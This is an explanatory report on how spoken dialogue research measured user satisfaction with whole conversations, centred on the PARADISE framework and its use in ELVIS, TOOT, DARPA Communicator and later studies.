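# How spoken dialogue research measured user satisfaction with whole conversations

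## What is a spoken dialogue system, and why rate its whole conversations?

A spoken dialogue system is a program that carries out a task with a person by voice, usually over the telephone. In the 1990s, laboratories and telephone companies built such systems for narrow subjects like train times, flights and bank balances. The caller speaks in ordinary sentences, the program asks for any missing details, and the call ends when the caller has the information or gives up.

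Researchers who built spoken dialogue systems came to judge them on whole conversations. Their main measure was user satisfaction, as rated by the user during or after the conversation. They used such judgements to compare systems and later also to train them. Developers of large language models, which have since taken over much of this work, also train on human judgements, but usually of single replies.

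### One request, step by step

*Dialogos* (Albesano, Baggia and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical system of the period, from CSELT, a telecommunications laboratory in Turin. It gave railway times in Italian over the public telephone network. A caller might ask, for example, to go from Turin to Milan in the evening.

First, the speech recognizer cuts the telephone signal into slices of a hundredth of a second and reduces each slice to 39 numbers that describe its sound. A neural network estimates which speech sounds the slices contain. The recognizer then searches for the most likely string of words, using these estimates and statistics on which kinds of word tend to follow which. Dialogos had a vocabulary of 3,471 words, of which 2,983 were place names, many of them easy to confuse over a telephone line.

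The next module, language understanding, extracts the details needed to search a timetable and ignores the rest. From this caller, it should extract a departure city (Turin), an arrival city (Milan) and a time (evening).

The dialogue manager receives those fragments and chooses what to do next. It needs the departure, arrival, date and time before it can search the timetable. It interprets each new item using the conversation so far, and it passes the recognizer a prediction of the next words. Here the date is missing, so it asks for it. If recognition keeps failing, it can ask the user to say a crucial item as a single isolated word. Once it has all four items, it queries the database, and a speech synthesizer reads the result aloud.

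The recognizer made many mistakes. In a field trial, 493 people from all over Italy placed 1,363 calls, and the system scored only 61% for word accuracy and 76% for understanding whole utterances. Yet 71.7% of the calls succeeded, including a few in which the system fell back on a default date or time. An early error often didn't make the call fail, because the dialogue manager could ask again. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, constructs a case in which the system recognizes only part of the first request, asks a follow-up question, and has everything it needs after the same number of turns as a system that recognized everything.

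In this report, a turn is one uninterrupted contribution by the system or the user, and an exchange is one system turn and the user turn that follows it. A dialogue-level rating applies to the whole conversation, while a turn-level or exchange-level rating applies to one step of it. *Spoken Dialogue Evaluation for the Bell Labs Communicator System* (2002) points out that dialogue-level measures do not show a designer which part of a call needs work. To identify those parts, the Bell Labs researchers had untrained raters score the system's responses turn by turn.

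### Scoring each answer against a key

The first tests shared by several laboratories hardly looked at conversation. In June 1990 American laboratories in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested their systems on questions about air travel. *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems* (Price, 1990) explains how the organizers made the answer key. A volunteer with a trip to plan asked questions of what he or she believed was a computer. One hidden person typed out the volunteer's words, and another looked up the answers in an airline database. The organizers corrected these answers where necessary and used them as the key. Each laboratory then ran its system on the same questions, and a standard program compared the results with the key.

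The scoring was automatic and repeatable, nobody could influence the result, and laboratories could compare their figures directly. But the organizers had to leave out every question that depended on what came before it. For example, "What about Continental 1295?" can't be answered without knowing that the caller has just asked for the fare on another flight. In *Beyond Class A* (1990), Hirschman, Dahl and colleagues found that only 63% of 774 sentences from the training data met the conditions for scoring. Another 19% needed context, and 17% had no answer in the database. Systems generally got 50 to 60% of the eligible questions right, so they were handling perhaps a third of what people had said. Price conceded that the tests ignored dialogue beyond a single query and its response.

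To fix this, Hirschman and colleagues proposed that testers give the system the earlier questions and the screens the original volunteer had seen before each new question, so that it could interpret the question in context. Combined with a special answer for unanswerable questions, this would have let the test use more than 90% of the data. But it would also have tied every system to one volunteer's conversation with the hidden operators. A system could earn no credit for asking a question back and taking the conversation in a different direction. The same proposal recommended also measuring user satisfaction and how well and how quickly users completed their tasks.

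Walker, Litman and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems* (1997) that this difficulty is general. An answer key needs one correct response to every utterance. But if there is a long list of trains, one system may summarize it, another may ask a question to narrow it down, and a third may read it out. Any of these can lead the caller to the right train, yet under a key written for one of them, the others count as wrong. An unhelpful reply can also count as correct. Sparck Jones notes that a reply can satisfy the caller's latest question and still miss the aim behind the call, such as travelling later in the day rather than earlier.

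### Two train-timetable agents

Measures taken over a whole call avoid this problem. A researcher can compare two systems on whether callers get what they need and how long it takes, even if the systems conduct the call differently. In 1995, Danieli and Gerbino reported such a comparison in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, using an earlier timetable system from the laboratory that built Dialogos. They ran two dialogue managers with the same recognizer and language-understanding module, so both had to cope with the same poor speech recognition.

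The first dialogue manager explicitly asked users to confirm what it had recognized. In the sample call, the user asks to go from Turin to Milan, and the recognizer mistakes Turin for Trento. The system asks whether the user wants to go from Trento to Milan, and the user says no. It then asks whether the departure city is Trento, and next where the user wants to leave from. After that, it asks the user to confirm Turin and then Milan. The system names a train in its ninth turn.

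The second manager confirmed implicitly, by including what it had recognized in its next question. A user asks to go from Milan to Rome, the recognizer mistakes Milan for Merano, and the system asks what time the user wants to leave Merano for Rome. The user objects, repeats "Milan" and adds "in the evening", all in one turn. This system names a train in its fourth turn. The risk is that the user will miss the error, or that the recognizer will fail on a long correction containing several pieces of information.

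Twenty people who had never used a computerized telephone service made 85 calls in a first trial, and fifteen members of the laboratory's staff made 63 calls in a second trial. Everyone tried both versions.

| | Explicit, new users | Implicit, new users | Explicit, staff | Implicit, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful calls | 77.6% | 51.0% | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Average number of turns | 20 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
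| Average call time | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s | 5 min 9 s | 2 min 59 s |
| System utterances that experts judged appropriate | 77.6% | 49.2% | 79.1% | 56.5% |
| Share of turns spent on corrections | 10.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |

The explicit agent succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections, but its calls took nearly twice as many turns and 1.6 to 1.7 times as much time. Confirmation was only part of the reason. The explicit agent also answered questions about fares and services, which the implicit agent did not, and it kept going when recognition failed, whereas the implicit agent referred the caller to a human operator after three requests for repetition. The gap in success halved in the second trial, where the callers were more cooperative and the recognizer did somewhat better, so the ranking may well depend on how good the recognizer is.

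Even if the figures are exactly right, they do not settle which agent is better, because they do not show how many extra minutes a higher chance of success is worth. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues made this their central complaint about existing measures, and they proposed using users' satisfaction ratings to decide how much each factor counts. Danieli and Gerbino had given their callers a questionnaire, but they compared the agents using call logs and two experts' reading of them. Their paper ends by asking for methods that assess a system from the user's point of view.

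### Kinds of measure

Objective measures need no human judgement, and the system can often compute them from its own log. They include call length, the number of turns, response time and the number of error messages. Subjective measures depend on the opinion of the user or of an observer who studies the call afterwards. The appropriateness scores in the table are therefore subjective, even though they are percentages.

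Task success can be checked mechanically in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the caller's goal, but with real callers someone has to judge what they wanted. Even in the Dialogos trial, the success rate was 71.7%, or 84.4% if one excluded the calls that evaluators judged to have failed because the caller did not cooperate.

No quantity in a log directly measures user satisfaction. In *A New Taxonomy for the Quality of Telephone Services* (2002), Möller sorted 37 measures from the literature, some taken automatically and some by experts, and found none that related directly to usability or user satisfaction. This is to be expected, because Möller defines quality as the user's judgement of how the service compared with what they wanted from it. Researchers can try to predict that judgement from logs, but they first have to ask users for it.

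The simplest way to measure user satisfaction is to ask a single question. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2026), Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues reviewed 122 studies, mostly of text systems and none later than 2021. These studies measured satisfaction more often than any other quality, and some used a single rating on a scale, which the reviewers doubt can capture satisfaction fully. A questionnaire covers more aspects of satisfaction, but researchers then have to decide how to combine the answers. Möller objected to the common practice of averaging ratings of things as different as the quality of the synthetic voice, how well the system seemed to understand, and whether the user expects to call again.

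Hone and Graham (2000) tried to make questionnaires more rigorous in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*. They had users of several speech systems rate their agreement with 50 statements, analysed 214 completed forms, and kept 34 statements that fell into six groups: accuracy of response, likeability, cognitive demand, annoyance, speed, and "habitability" (roughly, whether users know what they can say and what the system is doing). They presented SASSI as a first stage and wanted evidence of its validity before anyone adopted it for general use.

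Recommendation P.851 from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes how to run experiments in which people call a telephone service and then report on it, and includes questionnaires for them to answer (ITU, 2003). A supplement defines measures that developers can extract from logged calls to complement the users' answers (ITU, 2005).

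### Policy, reward and RLHF

The two Italian agents differed in their dialogue policy, the rule by which a system chooses its next action from the state of the conversation. Such a policy can include "confirm each city with a yes-or-no question before going on." Designers can write the rule by hand, or a program can learn one through reinforcement learning, by trying different actions over many conversations and shifting towards those that earn a higher score.

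That score is the reward, the number the system is trained to maximize. Choosing it means answering the question that the timetable comparison left open. Suppose a successful call earns a fixed number of points and every turn subtracts one. On the averages from the first trial, the explicit agent scores higher only if success is worth more than about 34 points. On those from the second trial, the threshold is about 75. Below these thresholds the implicit agent scores higher, and a learning system would tend towards shorter calls and more failures.

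Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, a program that generates text, using a reward learned from human judgements. Usually, people read two replies to the same preceding text and choose the better one, which is a response-level preference. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. These people need not have taken part in the conversation, and they do not rate how it turned out.

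## How does PARADISE score a whole conversation?

PARADISE ("paradigm for dialogue system evaluation") reduces a whole conversation to one number. Walker, Litman, Kamm and Abella developed it at AT&T Labs and published it in 1997. The score comes from a weighted formula called the performance function. It rises with task success, which is how far the conversation achieved what the user needed, and falls with dialogue costs, which designers want to keep low, such as turns, time or repairs. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, still describes PARADISE as a widely used baseline.

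Walker had already proposed scoring dialogues with a weighted formula of success minus costs, but Walker, Litman and colleagues acknowledge in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* that this proposal lacked a method for computing the weights. PARADISE derives them from users' ratings of whole conversations. A researcher has people hold conversations with a system, asks each person how satisfied they were, and looks for the weights with which success and costs best predict the answers. The researcher therefore doesn't have to decide how much speed matters compared with success.

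The 1997 paper demonstrates this on two train-timetable agents modelled on the Italian ones. Agent A explicitly confirms what it has recognized, and agent B confirms it implicitly. The calls and ratings are hypothetical, though the success figures roughly follow the Italian results. The example therefore shows how the method works but is not evidence of what real callers want.

### What the two sides have to exchange

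PARADISE starts with a table of the information that the caller and the system must exchange. Walker and colleagues call this table an attribute-value matrix, and theirs covers a small timetable of rush-hour trains between four cities.

| Item | Possible values | Who has to learn it | Correct value in the sample task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milan, Rome, Turin, Trento | System | Turin |
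| Arrival city | Milan, Rome, Turin, Trento | System | Milan |
| Part of the day | Morning, evening | System | Evening |
| Departure time | 6 am, 8 am, 6 pm, 8 pm | Caller | 8 pm |

The last column is the key for one task set by the experimenter, finding an evening train from Turin to Milan. After the call, the researcher fills in the same table with the values the two sides conveyed and compares it with the key. If calls to agents A and B both end with the four correct values, their tables are identical and the agents count as equally successful, even though they conducted the calls differently. This key specifies only the information the two sides should have exchanged by the end, unlike the answer keys of 1990.

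The table's rows depend on the task. If the system can also reserve seats and sell tickets, the table gets a fifth row for whether the caller wants to reserve or buy. Walker and colleagues also made a table for a system that talks a user through the repair of an electronic circuit. Its six rows are the circuit's identity number, its correct behaviour, its current behaviour, the type of fault, whether the user has corrected the fault, and whether the circuit now passes a test. If an item has several right answers, the key can list them all.

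### Task success

Suppose 100 people call each agent and each call involves four items, which gives 400 values to check per agent. The researcher enters them in a confusion matrix, a grid with the correct values along the top and the values from the calls down the side. In 25 of agent A's calls, for example, the departure city should have been Turin. The final table had Turin in 16 of them, Trento in five and Milan in one. In the other three, the system had filed a city under "arrival" instead.

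Agent A's calls ended with 318 of the 400 values correct, and agent B's with 236. Raw scores like these are hard to compare across systems with different tasks, because some tasks are easier to get right by luck. Guessing between morning and evening, for example, will be right about half the time. Walker and colleagues therefore measure success with the kappa coefficient (κ), which researchers commonly use to check how far two people agree when they sort things into categories. Here it measures how far the values from the actual calls agree with those in the keys.

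κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of values that match the key, and P(E) is the proportion expected to match by chance. To estimate P(E), the researcher takes each value's share of all the entries in the key, squares it, and adds up the squares. Turin as a departure city makes up 25 of the 400 entries, so it contributes (25/400)², or about 0.004. The sum for all 14 possible values is 0.079. P(E) is the same for both agents because their callers had the same tasks.

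For agent A, κ is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), which is 0.777. For agent B, whose P(A) is 0.59, κ is 0.555. κ is 1 when every value matches and 0 when the calls do no better than chance.

According to a footnote in the paper, putting all the items into one grid makes κ too high. The single grid treats a city and a departure time as if a system could easily confuse them, which lowers the number of matches expected by chance. One suggested remedy is to calculate κ for each item and take the average. On these data, that gives about 0.70 for agent A and 0.41 for agent B, so agent A still scores higher, but agent B looks a good deal worse than it did with the single grid.

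Researchers can also calculate κ for a single call, with P(A) as the share of its four values that are right. The call scores 1 if all four are right, 0.46 if two are, and 0.19 if one is. Unlike a plain success rate, this gives partial credit when a caller got half of what they needed.

### Dialogue costs

Only errors that remain at the end of a call lower κ. If the system mistakes Turin for Trento and the caller corrects it, the final table is right and success is complete. The correction counts as a cost.

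PARADISE allows any number of costs. Some measure efficiency, such as the length of the call in seconds or utterances. Others are meant to capture quality, such as the system's delay before answering or the share of its utterances that are inappropriate. The 1997 example uses the number of utterances and the number of repair utterances. An utterance here is roughly a sentence, so one turn can contain several.

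Agent A's sample call has 23 utterances, and ten of them are repairs. The repairs begin when the system asks whether the caller wants to leave from Trento and end when the caller confirms Milan. Agent B's sample call has ten utterances and one repair, in which the caller corrects the departure city to Turin and adds "in the evening". This counts as half a repair because the part of the day is new information.

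In this example, a person has to label each utterance with the table items it concerns and mark which utterances are repairs, though the system can log the length of the call by itself. If an utterance concerns two items, each gets half of its cost. A greeting serves the whole call, so it gets all four labels.

### Finding the weights

The measures have very different ranges. κ can't exceed 1, while the longest call below has 75 utterances. To make the measures comparable, the researcher converts each value into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that measure's average. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.

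N(x) = (x − average of x) / standard deviation of x

For example, the calls have 38.6 utterances on average, with a standard deviation of 18.9. Agent A's sample call of 23 utterances has a z-score of −0.83, so it is somewhat shorter than usual. The performance function is then:

Performance = α × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − w₂ × N(c₂) − …

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and α is the weight on success.

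The researcher calculates the weights from users' satisfaction ratings, collected in a survey. In the example, eight users call agent A and eight call agent B, and their ratings range from 1 to 6. A rating can be the answer to one question or the average of several answers. The researcher then runs a multiple linear regression, which finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. Because every measure is now on the same scale, a larger weight means the measure contributes more to the prediction.

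With κ, utterances and repairs all included, only κ and repairs turn out to be statistically significant predictors. Walker and colleagues run the regression again with just those two and get:

Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

This formula accounts for 92% of the variance in the 16 ratings. Such a close fit is possible because the data are invented, and the fit was much looser with real callers.

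These weights put task success and repairs on a common scale, which the Italian comparison lacked. On these data, a call that ends with two of its four values wrong scores 0.62 points lower than a fully successful one, and each repair utterance lowers the score by 0.063 points. By the users' ratings, then, two wrong values are about as bad as ten extra repairs. That figure comes from the data, but the researcher chose what to measure besides task success, what counts as a repair, and which questions to ask the users. The researcher also decided to treat user satisfaction as the thing to maximize.

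### Scoring the two agents

User 5 made the sample call to agent A, and user 11 made the one to agent B. Scoring them requires the averages and standard deviations over all 16 calls, which are 0.747 and 0.348 for κ, and 18.53 and 12.30 for repairs. Both calls succeeded completely, so each has a κ of 1 and a z-score for success of (1 − 0.747) / 0.348, or 0.73. User 5's call had ten repairs, so its z-score for repairs is (10 − 18.53) / 12.30, or −0.69. User 11's call had half a repair, so its z-score is −1.47.

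| | User 5 (agent A) | User 11 (agent B) | Average for agent A | Average for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Repair utterances | 10 | 0.5 | 27 | 10.1 |
| Points from success | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Points from repairs | 0.54 | 1.14 | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| Performance | 0.83 | 1.43 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction predicted from performance | 4.3 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
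| Actual satisfaction | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3.5 |

In 2006, Hajdinjak and Mihelič pointed out in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* that researchers have to convert the satisfaction ratings into z-scores too, which earlier papers on the method had not mentioned. A performance of 0 therefore predicts average satisfaction, and a performance of 1 predicts satisfaction one standard deviation above it. Hajdinjak and Mihelič recommend converting predictions, such as those in the second-last row, back to the original scale. The 16 ratings average 2.75, with a standard deviation of 1.84, so user 5's predicted rating is 2.75 + 0.83 × 1.84, or about 4.3.

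Agent B scores higher, although agent A completes the task more often. Six of agent A's eight users got everything they needed, compared with four of agent B's. But agent A's six successful users each had between 10 and 36 repair utterances, and none gave a rating above 4. One gave the lowest possible rating to a call that ended with every value correct after 30 repairs. Agent B's four successful users had at most three repairs and gave ratings of 5 or 6. Users whose calls failed gave a 1 or a 2 with either agent.

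Agent B scores higher because repairs have almost twice the weight of success and the agents differ much more in repairs (by 1.38 standard deviations) than in success (by 0.48). Agent A would score higher only if success had more than 2.8 times the weight of repairs. But B's lead is uncertain. With eight users per agent, the significance test gives only p < 0.07, meaning that if the agents were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance in nearly 7% of such experiments. Walker and colleagues call the difference a trend and recommend testing more users.

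This example does not show that callers prefer implicit confirmation, because its data are invented. In Danieli and Gerbino's real trials, the implicit agent spent a larger share of its turns on corrections, whereas in the invented data the explicit agent, agent A, has most of the repairs. The example also defines repairs more broadly, including the yes-or-no questions that agent A asks after an error. With different repair counts, the same method could have ranked agent A first.

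### Why the length of the call drops out

The regression started with the number of utterances as one of its measures, but the final formula omits it because long calls in this example nearly always have many repairs. The correlation between utterances and repairs is 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Once the formula includes repairs, adding the number of utterances explains less than one additional percentage point of the variance.

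These callers may still have minded long calls. Taken alone, length predicts their ratings slightly better than repairs do, with a correlation of −0.91 compared with −0.88. A formula using success and length would account for 87% of the variance and would also put agent B first. The regression shows only that length adds little to what repairs already predict. It can't show whether callers were annoyed by the repairs, the time they took, or both.

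Walker and colleagues consider it a strength that the method removes redundant measures, since the long lists of measures in earlier research overlapped in unknown ways. But Hajdinjak and Mihelič warn that if two measures correlate more strongly than 0.7, small errors in the data can change the weights a great deal. They advise keeping only the measure with the more significant relation to satisfaction and removing the other before running the regression. On these 16 calls, that rule would keep length and discard repairs. A designer would then conclude that calls should be shorter, while under the published formula, the designer would try to prevent repairs instead.

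### Scoring part of a conversation

PARADISE can also score a subdialogue, a stretch of conversation about one part of the task. These scores can show a designer which part of a call needs work. The item labels on the utterances mark where each subdialogue begins and ends. In agent A's sample call, Walker and colleagues identify one subdialogue that settles the departure city, from the question about leaving from Trento to the caller's confirmation of Turin. The next two utterances, about Milan, form another. Both are part of a longer subdialogue about the departure and arrival cities.

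To score part of a conversation, the researcher calculates κ and the costs for that part alone, then applies the weights from the whole conversations. The paper uses this method to compare how the two agents repair a wrong departure city. In the part of the confusion matrix that covers departure cities, agent A gets 78% right. Chance alone would give 26.5%, so κ is 0.70. Agent B's κ is about 0.33. For the costs, the paper assumes agent A needs an average of 6 repair utterances to fix a departure city and agent B needs 1.38.

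The z-scores now have to come from comparable stretches, which begin in the same situation and have the same effect. Agent A gets 0.71 for success and 0.72 for repairs, while agent B gets −0.71 and −0.94:

Agent A: 0.40 × 0.71 − 0.78 × 0.72 = −0.28

Agent B: 0.40 × (−0.71) − 0.78 × (−0.94) = 0.45

So agent B's way of repairing the city scores higher. Scoring parts of a call separately also lets a researcher test several design choices in the same set of calls. If the agents also differed in how they presented the trains, separate scores would distinguish the effect of that difference from the effect of the repairs, which a score for the whole call would combine.

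In the example, the average and standard deviation for κ come from just two figures, one per agent, a flaw that a real study would need to avoid. With two figures, the z-scores are always 0.71 and −0.71, however far apart the agents are, so Agent B would lose no more points if its κ were zero.

A more basic problem is that users rated only whole calls. The calculation assumes that whatever predicts satisfaction with a call also predicts how good each part of it is. Walker and colleagues think this assumption has a sound basis in theories of dialogue, which hold that the structure of a conversation follows the structure of its task, but they say researchers should test it. It could easily be wrong, because a few repairs to a city name may hardly bother a caller when the rest of the call goes smoothly, but bother them a lot when they come on top of other repairs.

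### Limits that the developers acknowledged

κ depends only on whether the values match the key, so it treats all matching solutions as equally good. A system that suggests an express train gets no more credit than one that suggests a slow local train, and it gets nothing for volunteering useful information. It may even end up with a lower score, since finding the better train can take a longer conversation. Walker and colleagues suggest using a version of κ that allows for degrees of agreement, or replacing it with a success measure designed for the task. In their later paper they add that the method does not distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. For a traveller, the difference can be considerable, because someone who has been given no train time knows to ask elsewhere.

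The formula also assumes that the effects of success and costs can be added together. Ten extra repairs lower the score of a successful call and a failed one by the same amount, whether they come at the beginning or the end. Walker and colleagues considered addition reasonable for these measures but accepted that data from later experiments might require a different form, such as one in which the effect of repairs depends on whether the call succeeds.

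Walker and colleagues were most cautious about applying the weights to other systems and tasks. Callers who want a train time may be bothered by different things than people repairing a circuit, so they wanted researchers to repeat the estimation on many tasks and dialogue strategies and see which measures stayed important. The z-scores are another obstacle, because they depend on the calls in the experiment. A call with ten repairs scores well here only because the average call has 18.5.

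Much of the method's practical value depends on whether the weights also work for new systems. Once researchers have the weights, they can score further conversations without surveying users, and a learning system can use the scores as its reward. But developers can't tell from the scores whether the weights are wrong for a new system, so they have to survey its callers to find out.

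## How well did PARADISE predict what users thought?

With real callers, PARADISE formulas explained between 18% and 63% of the variance in user satisfaction, compared with 92% in the invented example. Statisticians call this share R-squared (R²). It is 0 if a formula does no better than predicting the average rating for every call, and 1 if it predicts every rating exactly. Most researchers calculated it on the same calls they had used to set the weights, so their formulas would probably have done somewhat worse on new calls.

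### Email and train times at AT&T

PARADISE's developers, Walker and colleagues, first applied it to two of their own telephone systems. ELVIS read callers their email, and TOOT looked up Amtrak train times. The team tested two versions of each system. One version of ELVIS told callers at every step what they could say, while the other let them take the lead. When no train matched a request, one version of TOOT said so, and the other offered the closest earlier and later trains.

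Callers got their tasks from a web page. In one ELVIS task, they had to find a message from Kim and note the time and place of a meeting. After each task, they entered what they had found, said whether they thought they had completed the task, and answered a survey about that call. The researchers used these entries and the system's log to calculate κ, the measure of task success corrected for chance.

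Three measures predicted satisfaction with ELVIS: whether callers believed they had completed the task, how accurately the system had recognized their speech, and how long the call took. The first two also predicted satisfaction with TOOT, but the third predictor was how often callers interrupted the system, not call length. When the researchers pooled the two sets of calls, they got the same three predictors as for ELVIS, which had supplied most of the data.

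Recognition accuracy had a larger weight than call length, although designers had often assumed that callers care most about speed. Walker and colleagues suggested that people are poor judges of elapsed time but notice when a system misunderstands them or asks them to repeat something. Of the two versions of ELVIS, the one that directed callers scored higher on average, partly because the other recognized speech much less accurately and was harder to learn. TOOT's two versions did not differ significantly.

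Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000), in *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Peformance*, fitted such formulas to some of the calls to two systems and used them to predict satisfaction in other calls. They checked whether the formulas carried over between systems, experimental conditions and groups of users. They concluded that the formulas carry over well between the two systems, and called them a first approximation to a general model.

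The journal article *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE* (Walker, Kamm and Litman, 2000) presented this approach. A class at the University of Pittsburgh, including Bruninghaus, Soller and Bell, wrote questions about it. One student quoted the article's statement that the ELVIS model explained 55% of the variance. Another suspected that the models carried over to other systems only in the sense that they predicted equally poorly for all of them. That is a fair point, because a formula could explain half the variance in user satisfaction for each of two systems, and so carry over perfectly, while leaving the other half unexplained.

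### The Communicator evaluations

A much larger test came from DARPA's Communicator programme, which funded systems that plan trips by telephone. In June 2000, recruited callers phoned nine of these systems, built by different companies and universities. After each call they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with five statements: that it was easy to get the information they wanted, that the system was easy to understand, that they knew what they could say, that the system worked as expected, and that they would like to use it regularly. The sum of the five ratings, from 5 to 25, was their satisfaction score.

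Walker, Passonneau and Boland analysed 662 of these calls in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*. A formula with four standard measures explained 37% of the variance in user satisfaction. Task completion had the largest weight (0.45), followed by word recognition accuracy (0.17), the length of the call (−0.15) and the average length of the system's turns (0.12).

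The organizers repeated the evaluation in 2001 under more realistic conditions. All the callers were frequent travellers, and they often used the system to plan trips they meant to take. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, by Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, compares the two years. It uses slightly different measures for 2000, which raise the variance explained to 38%.

| | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
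| Calls | 662 | 1,242 |
| Systems | 9 | 8 |
| Period | 9 days | 6 months |
| Systems each caller used | All nine | One |
| Calls about the caller's own trips | 137 | 694 |
| Variance explained | 38% | 27% |
| Weight of task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Weight of speech recognition | 0.21 (accuracy) | −0.17 (errors) |
| Weight of call length | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Weight of the length of system turns | 0.14 | 0.41 |

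The four strongest predictors were the same in both years, which suggests that they matter consistently for travel systems, but their weights changed considerably. Call length mattered three times as much in 2001. Walker and colleagues thought this might be because the systems now completed more tasks. They attributed the poorer fit to more varied tasks and callers, and to each person using only one system. People who use only one system can't compare it with others, as people who try nine in a few days can, so they have to judge it by their own standards.

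#### Counting what the system did

The standard measures record how long the system spoke but not what it was doing, so Walker, Passonneau and Boland labelled every system utterance with its dialogue act, such as requesting information, confirming it or apologizing. The labels also showed which part of the trip the utterance concerned, and whether it was about the task, the communication itself or how to use the system. A program could assign these labels without error because the systems used a limited set of sentence templates.

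Adding eight measures based on these labels raised the variance explained from 37% to 42%. With 662 calls, eight irrelevant measures would add less than one percentage point on average, so most of the gain is probably real, although the researchers had chosen the eight from a much longer list. Walker and colleagues interpreted several of the measures as landmarks that showed how far a call had got. For example, a system usually asked for the travel date only after it had understood the two cities. A caller who gets through a whole travel plan before the call fails is likely to be less annoyed than one who can't get the destination across, but a simple completion score counts both calls as failures.

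Explicit confirmation also went with higher satisfaction in the Communicator systems (a weight of 0.11). These systems tended to collect all the details and confirm them together before searching the database, or to ask for confirmation after repeated misunderstandings. We can therefore infer little from this result about confirming one city at a time, as the more cautious of the two Italian timetable systems did.

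Tree-shaped models, in which a measure can matter more in some calls than in others, fit even better, at up to 48%. Walker and colleagues had not yet tested any of these models on unseen calls.

#### Why callers seemed to like long system turns

In both years, callers gave higher ratings when the system's turns were longer. Hardly anyone enjoys listening to long stretches of synthetic speech, so the researchers suspected that long turns only indicated that the system had got as far as presenting flights. They tested this on the 2000 data by removing turn length from the formula to see whether the amount of flight information would replace it. It didn't, and the fit became worse, so they had no explanation for the higher ratings.

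Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues report in *DARPA Communicator* that removing the measure from the 2001 formula cut the variance explained from 27% to 19% and made task completion the most important predictor. Nearly a third of the variance the formula explained therefore depended on a measure that nobody could interpret with confidence. A designer who used its weight as a guide would make the system talk more, but nothing in the data suggests that this would make callers happier.

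### Perceived or actual success?

Task completion meant different things in the two Communicator formulas. In 2000, annotators judged from the records whether the caller had booked the assigned trip, some other trip or none. In 2001, the measure came from callers' reports of what they had needed and what they thought they had booked. The distinction matters because callers who are wrong about the outcome may still be satisfied, for example if they wrote down the wrong meeting time.

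In the ELVIS study, perceived completion was a significant predictor and κ was not. In *Evaluation of a Speech-driven Telephone Information Service Using the PARADISE framework*, Smeele and Waals cite the 2000 study by Walker, Kamm and Boland as further evidence that perceived success predicts satisfaction better than actual success does. They tested this on a Dutch flight information service called Irene. They asked colleagues at their research institute to call it and book a flight, and 63 filled in the questionnaire. A formula that included perceived success explained 63% of the variance in satisfaction, and one based on actual success explained 60%. With so few callers, that difference is too small to favour either.

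Even where perceived success predicts satisfaction better, part of its advantage may come from callers reporting both on the same form, since a bad mood can lower both answers. Perceived success is also less useful in practice, because a system can't log what a caller believes, and a developer who has to ask callers about success might as well ask about satisfaction too. Walker, Passonneau and Boland hoped that logged events, such as the system's acknowledgement of a booking, could eventually replace human judgements of completion.

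Across all these studies, task completion and speech recognition were the most dependable predictors of satisfaction. The effect of call length varied between systems. Longer calls were associated with lower satisfaction for ELVIS and in the Communicator evaluations, but length had no significant effect for TOOT, and satisfaction with Irene rose with the number of turns the caller took. Irene probably differed because 15 of its 21 unsuccessful calls went wrong when the system asked for the departure city, so a caller who took more turns had usually got further.

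### What happens without recognition errors

Hajdinjak and Mihelič suspected that speech recognition accuracy predicted user satisfaction so strongly because recognizers were so poor. If a system keeps mishearing people, they may barely notice how well it otherwise conducts the conversation. To find out what else affects satisfaction, the researchers had a hidden human do the speech understanding in two experiments with a weather information service.

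In the experiment with 76 users, this person also decided how the system should respond. In the one with 68 users, a newly written dialogue manager made those decisions. Each user first had to find a particular forecast, then was given a situation designed to prompt their own questions, and could finally ask anything else. Users also answered eight survey questions, worth up to five points each. The researchers tried to predict the total score and the sum of the four answers they thought reflected the quality of the dialogue manager.

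| | 76 users, human managed the dialogue | 68 users, program managed the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors of the total score | Replies that no data were available (−0.69); replies directing the user to available data (−0.16) | Share of system moves that checked earlier information (−0.30); time per task (−0.23); κ (0.18) |
| Variance explained, outliers removed | 58% | 26% |
| Variance explained, all data | 44% | 18% |
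| Predictors of the four dialogue-manager answers | Replies that no data were available (−0.61); perceived completion of the first task (0.21); replies directing the user to available data (−0.16) | Share of moves that checked earlier information (−0.35); κ (0.35); share of moves that gave information (0.35); share of requests the user abandoned (−0.17) |
| Variance explained, outliers removed | 59% | 46% |
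| Variance explained, all data | 39% | 34% |

Hajdinjak and Mihelič point out that researchers often remove outliers, observations unusually far from the rest, before a regression. But a developer who wants to predict new callers' ratings can't leave out the unusual callers. The figures for all the data are therefore a better guide to how useful the formulas would be, although even these were calculated on the same calls used to set the weights.

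None of the predictors in the first experiment's formula for the dialogue manager was significant in the second experiment, so the two formulas have no predictor in common. Hajdinjak and Mihelič attribute this to the change of dialogue manager. They think being told that there were no data no longer spoiled the conversation because the program in the second experiment consistently guided people towards available forecasts.

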